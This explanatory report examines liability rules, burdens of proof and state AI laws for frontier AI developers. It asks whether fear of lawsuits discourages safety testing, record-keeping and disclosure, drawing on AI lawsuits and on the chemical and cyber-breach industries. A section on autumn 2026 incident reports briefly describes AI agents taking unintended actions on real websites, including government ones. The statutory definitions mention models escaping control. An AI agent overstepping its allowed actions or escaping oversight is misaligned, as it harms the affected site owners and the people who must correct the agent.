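# Burden of proof and liability rules for frontier AI developers' safety conduct

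## What is at issue and the legal terms needed

Liability rules determine who pays when an activity harms someone, while rules on the burden of proof determine who loses when the evidence is weak or evenly balanced. Both matter to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments and campaigners have begun suing them over safety. LAist, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to halt further development. Within days, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

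A rule that makes it easier to hold developers liable may deter dangerous shortcuts. But it may also discourage developers from looking for dangers and writing them down, since what they write can be shown to a jury.

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its security staff propose testing how much further people with modest hacking skills get into a simulated network when they have the model's help. The test would take time, and if the results were bad, someone would have to decide whether to write them up in full or leave them in a chat thread. The developer releases the model. Five months later, an attacker uses it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm ruins $40 million of equipment at a hospital chain, which sues the developer.

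The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) described a very similar one, in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and an attacker uses it to build a worm they could not have built otherwise. They thought it plausible that existing US law would make the developer liable.

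### Who has to prove what

The hospitals would sue in tort, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. Each US state has its own version. By default, the party who sues must prove the case. To prove negligence, the ordinary tort claim, the hospitals must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care (a "breach") and that this failure caused their damage.

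"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a judge or jury to decide the claim. If the hospitals have evidence of the worm and the ruined equipment but none of what the developer did or failed to do before release, the judge can end the suit before a jury hears it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court once both sides have presented their evidence. If the jury finds the evidence about the developer's care evenly balanced, the hospitals lose.

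The standard of proof is how convinced the jury must be. According to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), in the online magazine AI Frontiers, the usual standard in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence, a stricter civil standard, requires the court to find the fact highly probable.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses both standards in a single provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Suppose the engineer who ran the test takes the result to the attorney general, in a disclosure the Act protects, and the developer fires the engineer. The engineer must show by a preponderance that unlawful retaliation contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate,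 independent reasons. This is a burden shift, a rule that moves a duty of proof from the injured party, or the government, to the developer. The provision covers only retaliation suits, so it doesn't help the hospitals.

A presumption is a fact that the court takes as true once a party has shown some other fact, and a rebuttable presumption stands only until the other side disproves it. A legislature could tell courts to presume that a developer with no record of a pre-release test failed to take care. The developer could still win by proving that it did test or that it took equally good precautions. The drafter would have to specify whether the developer must persuade the court or only produce some contrary evidence, because the two demands differ a great deal in practice. AI Frontiers also described a Rhode Island bill under which, where a tort claim depends on a defendant's state of mind,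 courts would presume that the AI system had the required state of mind.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts weigh the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of the precaution. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose the test, and the fixes it would lead to, cost $1 million and would cut the chance of a $40 million loss by five percentage points. The precaution would avoid $2 million in expected harm, so skipping it is negligent under this formula. Juries do not usually do such calculations, and before the attack nobody would have had the five-point figure, a rough version of which the test is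 meant to provide.

In practice, courts rely on more tangible evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a court will often treat the breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature designed the statute to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred. Falling short of industry standards and customs also counts heavily. So if the developer skipped attacker tests that all its rivals run before release, the hospitals have a good argument even if the developer's files contain no incriminating document. A developer normally has to comply with regulation to escape liability, but compliance alone is not enough.

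Strict liability is liability for harm caused, regardless of how much care the defendant took. Under it, the hospitals would not need to prove anything about the test. US courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add to it. They also tend not to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's possession. Product liability, the branch of tort law for defective goods, mixes strict and negligence-like standards. Courts have generally classed software as a product only when it comes inside a physical one, though some states' courts may yet class AI systems as products. Scholars disagree about whether strict liability should reach further into AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) offers a qualified defence of negligence,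 which the literature largely opposes.

Under either standard the hospitals must prove causation, which may be the harder part of their case. They have to find out that the attacker used AI, and then which model. Other companies may have modified the model or built the service through which the attacker reached it. The developer will also argue that the attacker, not the developer, wrote the worm. Courts now tend to hold that a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, but they apply that idea loosely. Some have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states could well differ on AI.

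A developer with a test report that its model helps attackers will find it very hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many experts and frontier developers already warn of serious misuse, and that these warnings also support a finding of foreseeability. A developer that skips the test to avoid knowing the result therefore gains less on this point than it might hope.

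### Three triggers of liability

A liability rule also needs a trigger, the event that makes the developer liable. One trigger is breaking a listed rule. For example, a developer that doesn't publish a summary of its test results when a statute requires one owes the penalty even if its model never harms anyone. Another is failing to take care, as in negligence, where the court judges the developer's conduct as a whole against a general standard. The third, used in effects-based liability, is what the conduct caused or was likely to cause, regardless of its purpose or whether it appears on a list of forbidden acts.

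"Effect" has a wider meaning in competition law than in tort because it includes likely effects, and this matters when a drafter borrows the term from one field for the other. The US Clayton Act bars mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government can block a merger before any price has risen. Strict liability in tort requires actual harm, so if a computer worm threatens hospitals, there is nothing to compensate until it reaches them.

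The difference affects how much the test report matters in court. Under a rule based on competition law, a state could act against the developer on the day of release by showing that the model was likely to help attackers, and the developer's report would be the obvious evidence. Under strict tort liability, the report matters much less because the hospitals need not show what the developer knew.

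New York enacted a rule about likely effects in 2025 and repealed it a few months later. According to PYMNTS, the original version of the state's RAISE Act barred developers from any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Applying the ban meant judging both the likely effect of a deployment and whether the risk was reasonable, and a developer could violate it before any harm occurred. The list of violations in the amended Act, published by the New York State Senate, includes no similar ban.

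### What to deter and what to protect

A safety practice is something a developer does to find, reduce or report risk. The term covers testing, bringing in outside evaluators, monitoring how people use a model, keeping records, securing the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), delaying a release and disclosing incidents. At each stage of the running case, a rule could discourage either harmful or useful conduct.

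| Stage | Conduct a rule should deter | Conduct it might chill |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Releasing the model without a serious test | Running a demanding test that may produce a bad result |
| Recording | Falsifying or destroying results | Writing a frank report, including doubts and near misses |
| Acting on the result | Releasing with a known danger and no fix | Fixing part of the problem and admitting what remains |
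| Disclosing | Misleading regulators or the public | Telling regulators, outside experts and rivals what went wrong |

Skipping the test is the difficult case because it is a shortcut that a rule should punish, but a developer might also do it out of fear of its own records. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of tort liability to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which is troubling because society relies heavily on those developers to find them.

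### What California and New York add

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, are similar. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both place most of their duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results. Both Acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

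| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds to believe, that it occurred |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
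| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general; no private right to sue |
| Remedies under other law, including tort | Unaffected | Unaffected |

These are mainly duties to publish and report, and lawmakers softened them from earlier versions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed assessments of internally used models from public view. New York's original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS.

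Neither Act would do much about the hospitals' worm. Under both, a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A model that helps a human attacker write a worm probably does none of these, and $40 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would break the law by skipping the test only if it had promised one in its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

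The hospitals therefore still depend on tort law for compensation. If the developer had broken its published framework, the hospitals could offer the breach as evidence of negligence. If the developer had only failed to publish a document, that would be weaker evidence, because it is harder to connect to the worm's escape.

### Later changes and federal preemption

States have kept adding to this layer. In 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, combines duties like California's with independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement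 unit on 17 November 2026, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* noted.

The main threat to these laws is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute as of early December 2026. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the weaker federal actions so far: a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework of March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

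The White House framework would matter most to the hospitals if Congress enacted it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026), it would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their products. The attacker is such a third party. The July version of a narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would have preserved generally applicable law, which should include negligence. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case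 for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

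## How liability can discourage testing, recording and disclosure

As long as a tort suit is the hospitals' best hope, their lawyers will want to read whatever the developer wrote about its model before releasing it. The developer's lawyers know this when the security staff propose their test.

### From a test to a punitive award

Suppose the staff run the test and find that the model helps novice attackers a great deal. Somebody writes this finding down, if only in a chat thread. When the hospitals sue, they obtain both the test report and the thread through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

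The result helps the hospitals with almost every part of their case. It makes the attack foreseeable, and it supports breach, because a developer that knew of the danger and released the model unchanged has a poor claim to reasonable care. It also supports causation by showing that the model could do what the attacker needed. Ramakrishnan adds that the result could justify punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant and would be its most expensive use. US law allows them for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's rights, and the modern standard is conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. That is harder to prove against a developer that never tested for the danger, though a jury might call a deliberate refusal to test reckless. If the jury added punitive damages of twice the hospitals' $40 million loss, the developer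 would owe $120 million in total, largely because of its own report.

Skipping the test can also help the developer in court. To win in negligence, the hospitals must show that the developer would have seen a bad result and then delayed or fixed the model, which is hard to do when nobody knows what the test would have found. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, considers this a serious obstacle for injured people. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would find a way round it, as they have before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the developer gains much less by skipping the test. Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's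 version is unusually generous to plaintiffs, but he finds similar leniency throughout negligence law.

Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods have the same incentive to avoid learning about risks, but federal regulators can demand tests, reports and recalls from them. Ramakrishnan argues that the lack of such a regime for AI gives a self-interested developer even more reason to stay ignorant. He bases this argument on incentives and the history of litigation over toxic substances. The publication duties in California and New York now put a little regulatory pressure on AI developers. Direct evidence from inside AI companies would be hard to find, since a company that drops a test out of legal caution has little reason to record why.

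### Strict liability, negligence and missing logs

Safety records can expose a company to liability by proving that it was at fault. Ramakrishnan says strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, is at most a partial solution. A jury can still award punitive damages under strict liability, and it is still likely to award more for pain and suffering when the defendant behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

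Strict liability also makes any document that ties the model to the harm more damaging to the developer, because the injured party no longer has to prove fault and causation is most of what is left to prove. Under negligence, the most damaging documents are those about what the developer knew and failed to do. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that each rule is worse than the other in one respect.

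His example concerns how a developer releases its model. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and give customers access through an API, which can log their requests, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines without such a log. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but it also makes it much harder for victims of a cyberattack to show that the attacker used that particular model. The causation requirement therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier release under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a jury may also find the riskier release careless, which gives developers a reason to avoid it that strict liability does not.

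Some invented figures for the hospitals' worm show how much this can matter. They assume that the attack happens either way.

| | Access through an API, with logs | Published weights, no logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the hospitals can prove which model the attacker used | 60% | 10% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $24 million | $4 million |
| Chance that a jury finds the release negligent | 20% | 90% |
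| Expected damages under negligence | $4.8 million | $3.6 million |

Having no logs saves the developer $20 million under strict liability and $1.2 million under negligence. If the court also relaxes the proof of causation because the carelessness is plain, and the 10% becomes 15%, publishing the weights costs $5.4 million and the saving disappears. Real developers publish weights for many other reasons, such as winning users and helping researchers. But the same arithmetic applies to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and must decide how long to store its logs.

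### Testing as evidence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed.

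*AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, from the advocacy outlet Daily Citizen, reports the parents' argument that OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single harmful questions and so never learned how it would behave in long conversations like Adam's. GPT-4o scored 100% for self-harm instructions on that test. The parents take this score, which OpenAI uses as evidence of care, as a sign that the test was too easy, and they cite OpenAI's fuller testing of a later model, GPT-5, to show the earlier test's weakness. A precedent for using better tests in this way could discourage developers from improving their methods, though a court that accepted any passed test as proof of care would set a worse one.

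Monitoring records play a similar role. According to figures in the suit reported by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. In their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the parents argue that the company's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. They also rely on OpenAI's rules for its models. According to TIME, guidelines from 2022 told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI changed them shortly before launching GPT-4o so that the chatbot would not quit such conversations. The parents first accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, but the amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct, as eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* noted. Intentional misconduct is the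 more serious charge and strengthens a demand for punitive damages.

Adam's father, Raine (2025), told a Senate committee that public reporting had confirmed the allegation about the single week of testing, so the allegation did not depend on a document from discovery. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, quotes an employee's remark that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. If a developer tests less to avoid creating damaging records, its staff still remember what it skipped, and some of them talk to journalists.

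No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's testing was adequate. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. By August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had reached the stage of approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a related case, a federal judge also made a procedural ruling in April 2026, allowing two suits over connected deaths to proceed in parallel because their allegations differed enough, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's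 suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### Suits over what monitoring had flagged

Other plaintiffs have built their cases mainly on a developer's own warnings. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports survivors' allegations that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for attack planning about eight months before the shooting, and that an internal safety team recommended telling the police. The survivors also allege that company leaders vetoed the referral and closed the account, and that the shooter opened another. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people who make such decisions do not put safety first. Altman has apologised for the failure to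 report the account.

British Columbia has also sued, seeking both compensatory and punitive damages. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's leaders had judged that the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent threat, and the company also cited the user's privacy.

These plaintiffs would have a much weaker case without the flag and the reviewers' advice, so a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that monitoring less is safer. But the plaintiffs object to how OpenAI's leaders responded to the warning, and the same records would have been the company's best defence if it had called the police.

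Companies' incentive to monitor users' conversations probably depends more on how the court defines OpenAI's duty than on whether OpenAI wins. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November that the court should not hold it to the standard of psychotherapists, who must alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats. If the court imposed a duty to warn that arose only from what a company actually knew, a company that never looked at its users' conversations would never owe one. If the duty also covered what a careful company would have found out, a company could not defend itself by saying it had not looked.

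In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that a human reviewer then had it restored. Most of her case again concerns the failure to act, but her lawyers also argue in a footnote that the existence of a dedicated flag for mass-casualty weapons strongly suggests that such content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT. A developer might equally build such a detector because the danger is rare but terrible. If courts accepted the inference, merely building a detector would count against a company, whatever it did with the alerts. So far this is only a plaintiff's argument. Within about a week of the filing, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain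 Blocked, Judge Says*.

Records filed in court may become public. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy and the judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. In the Raine case, OpenAI (2025) filed the transcripts under seal, and the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

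Plaintiffs can also quote a company's public warnings. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said some AI chiefs had called for a global slowdown and so must know their technology is dangerous, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

### When records help the developer

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make a credible case in *Catastrophic Liability* that, contrary to the advice of lawyers who recommend silence, thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure because it proves care. They start from the point that US courts require reasonable care, which may be more than customary care. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner in breach of duty for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By that reasoning,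 a developer cannot defend its testing by showing that its rivals test as little, and it needs a record of its own decisions to show that they were reasonable.

Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They also point to aviation software firms, which must document their work throughout a program's life, and believe this requirement has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Because those records are compulsory, the aviation example is weak evidence about AI developers that are free to keep none. US nuclear operators also have a statutory cap on what they can owe after an accident, so candour puts less of their money at risk.

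Ramakrishnan accepts part of this. He notes that under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice in testing offers some protection against ruinous damages. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise proposes that courts treat the safety measures built into an AI system as evidence of the standard of care, which could help either side.

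Whether the hospital test would help or hurt the developer depends on the result and what the developer does next. A clean result from a demanding test helps. So does a bad result followed by a fix or a delay, since the report then shows that the company weighed the danger and acted to reduce it. A bad result followed by an unchanged release is ruinous, so a developer that expects to ignore its findings has a strong reason not to test. The law can be hard on that developer for releasing the model, but it also needs to penalize the failure to test.

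The harder case is when testing reveals a problem that the developer can only partly fix. Suppose new safeguards block most of the attacks in the test, but the staff write that a determined novice could still get through. The developer releases the model, and a determined novice does get through. The report shows both that the developer took care and that it knew of the remaining danger, and the developer cannot predict which will matter more to a jury. Frontier developers will often be in this position because they have no way to make a capable model perfectly safe. If fear of liability discourages careful companies as well as careless ones from recording risks, it probably does so here, by making their reports vaguer about what remains unsolved.

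### The incident reports of autumn 2026

Both leading US developers published damaging material about their own models in the autumn of 2026, with no promise of reduced liability. OpenAI had released 19 accounts of misbehaviour by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

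Congress offered companies little encouragement to disclose. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators of both parties were pressing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents. That push had begun by the start of October, before Anthropic's report and the last of OpenAI's, so it was not a punishment for those reports. Congress had not turned it into law by early December, but both companies published while senators were openly discussing how to make them liable for this kind of event.

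The reports are good evidence against the strongest version of the chilling argument, that no company will volunteer bad news without legal protection. They are weaker evidence about the hospital test. Anthropic described the impact of its incidents as minimal, so it risked little in damages by admitting them. Many of the actions also involved other people's systems, whose owners might have discovered them anyway, and a company that expects to be exposed is better off disclosing first. A test result that exists only in the developer's files is easier to keep quiet. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that they investigated less thoroughly or left out.

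### Other reasons for silence

Much of developers' reluctance to test, record and disclose would remain if nobody could sue them. Ramakrishnan himself attributes the incentive to avoid bad news largely to market pressure, which tort suits strengthen. The best-known allegation of skimped testing also involves market pressure. The Raines accuse Altman of cutting GPT-4o's tests short to beat Google, a motive unrelated to keeping evidence from a jury. Removing liability would not have given GPT-4o another week of testing and might have led to even less.

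The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's leaders of protecting the brand, which the company disputes. Concern for reputation is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits, because lawsuits are one of the main ways internal documents reach newspapers. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the financial losses. If so, a statute that capped damages but left discovery and open courtrooms unchanged would relieve less of the fear than its drafters expected. A statute that kept safety records out of court altogether would relieve more of it, but would also deprive injured people of evidence and the public of information.

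Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how novices broke into the simulated network would help future attackers, and the weapons advice in the Tumbler Ridge logs would help future shooters. A developer with that concern can report to a regulator in confidence, and does not need immunity to do so. Privacy can also constrain disclosure, although Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's policy already allowed it to share users' data with the authorities to protect the public.

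Organisations also avoid unwelcome knowledge out of habit. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures. Individual employees may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. A law that protects the company from lawsuits over a frank report does not help an engineer who expects to be fired for writing it. The retaliation rule in California's SB 53, which places a heavy burden of proof on the employer, helps that engineer more than any liability shield for the developer.

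A drafter can learn something about why a developer is reluctant by asking what it would accept. A developer that fears juries should be willing to run the test and give the full result to a regulator if plaintiffs cannot obtain it. A developer that fears rivals or bad publicity will want confidentiality, whatever the rule on damages. A developer that is racing a competitor to release will say it has no time for the test, even with these protections.

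## What liability did to safety practices in other industries

Chemical makers, carmakers, doctors and online services had to consider the risk of lawsuits when making safety decisions long before AI developers did. Researchers have studied how they responded, though rarely with a good comparison group. The evidence covers whether companies look for and report dangers, and whether they keep bringing useful products to market.

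### Chemicals nobody tested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) is the best-known argument that liability discourages testing. It starts from a 1984 survey in which the US National Research Council found no toxicity data for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 unregulated chemicals on the market. Wagner, a law professor, attributed part of this gap to the rules of proof. A cancer patient who sues a chemical maker must produce scientific evidence that the chemical causes the disease, and there is usually none if the maker never studied it. Some courts excuse a company whose research was state of the art, but others do not. Even where they do, a company loses this defence if a jury decides that its research fell slightly short, and its adverse results then become evidence against it.

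Cost is a weak excuse for skipping the most basic test, a bacterial screen, which Wagner priced at $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical. A full cancer study, however, could cost millions.

She also gathered data on 43 chemicals covered by a federal right-to-know law. For each one she counted patents, safety studies and published court opinions, then calculated the correlations between the counts, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

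| Counts compared across the 43 chemicals | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Patents and long-term laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Patents and epidemiological studies (of disease in exposed people) | 0.6 |
| Epidemiological studies and court cases | 0.94 |

Wagner took the 0.09 as a sign that companies invested in using these chemicals without investing in their safety, and the 0.94 as compelling evidence that research attracts lawsuits. The 0.94 deserves less weight than its size suggests, because a handful of chemicals produce most of the correlation. Her appendix lists no epidemiological studies for 32 of the 43 chemicals, and it enters three forms of xylene separately with identical totals. Lawsuits can also prompt research, as they did for the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Of the 195 human studies whose authors she could trace, 95% came from universities and research institutions, so the correlation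 is little evidence of what happens to a company that tests its own product.

Wagner conceded that nobody could prove tort rules cause the ignorance. Companies have other reasons to avoid long-term testing, since customers rarely reward it, rivals can use published results for free, and managers have often moved on before a slow disease appears. Wagner later added in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that environmental law penalises companies for assessing their own harms by subjecting them to extra regulation. The council's survey also suggests that testing mandates matter a great deal. It found no toxicity data for 25% of drug ingredients, compared with 76% to 82% of ordinary commercial chemicals. Makers of both can face tort suits, but drug makers generally have to test before they sell.

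Her case histories are better evidence of deliberate ignorance. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, although one of its directors had written that the company lacked adequate animal data on long-term safety. Johnson & Johnson received 150 serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980, but by the time of trial it had not studied whether tampon use was linked to vaginal infection. Its experts then argued that no study had proved that tampons caused toxic shock.

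Wagner proposed easing the injured party's burden of proving causation when a chemical maker had skipped a minimum test, and giving makers with state-of-the-art research a dependable defence. She did not conclude that makers should face less liability. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) kept to that general approach, arguing that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

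The hospitals suing over the worm would face a similar problem of proof, but an AI developer has less to gain from ignorance than a chemical maker. The worm took five months to appear, while cancer can take decades. Outside researchers can also test a released model, and there are only a small number of frontier models to cover, compared with tens of thousands of chemicals.

### Breach reports nobody wrote

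Evidence on record-keeping comes from companies that have suffered cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews. A companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), reports on 69 interviews: 28 with lawyers, 20 with technical investigators, 16 with insurers and five with others.

After a breach, a lawyer for the company often hires the investigators. Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are privileged, so opponents cannot demand them in discovery, and the lawyer hopes to extend that protection to the investigation. A document that looks like ordinary business advice is harder to protect. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers therefore often told investigators not to recommend better defences, restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and increasingly asked for no final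 report. According to Woods and colleagues, some lawyers who did allow a report suggested changes that obscured the cause of the breach.

This is good evidence that fear of disclosure changes what people write down. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, but they reached employees at 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. They did not measure whether companies with thinner records suffered more attacks afterwards. The damage to security is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because an engineer who never receives a list of repairs is less likely to make them.

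Lawsuits are only one cause of this secrecy. State laws require companies to reveal only limited facts about a breach, so secrecy also protects them from regulators and bad publicity. Insurers steer their customers towards particular law firms, and Schwarcz and colleagues raise the more cynical possibility that lawyers stress confidentiality because it keeps them in charge. The practice also seems partly habitual, since it began with thefts of personal data, which often led to litigation, and spread to ransomware attacks, which led to it less often.

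Of these industries, this one most resembles frontier AI. Its breach reports, like a developer's test reports, explain how a complex computer system failed, and American discovery rules apply to both. The main difference is that a breached company already has an incident to defend, whereas the developer in the running case would be testing before anyone was hurt. The developer would find it harder to claim privilege for a routine pre-release test, so a nervous lawyer might advise against running it.

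### Prodigy's moderators

A libel case from the 1990s shows how a court can penalise monitoring. In October 1994 an anonymous user of a message board on Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. In 1991 a federal court had held that a rival service, CompuServe, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because CompuServe did not review it and had no reason to know what was in it.

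Prodigy did try to control what its users posted. It marketed itself as a family service, published content guidelines, ran software that screened for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for its users' words much as a newspaper is for its letters page. The judge accepted that Prodigy had exposed itself to more liability than services that chose not to exercise such control. (Regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont from the securities industry the following year, and its leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

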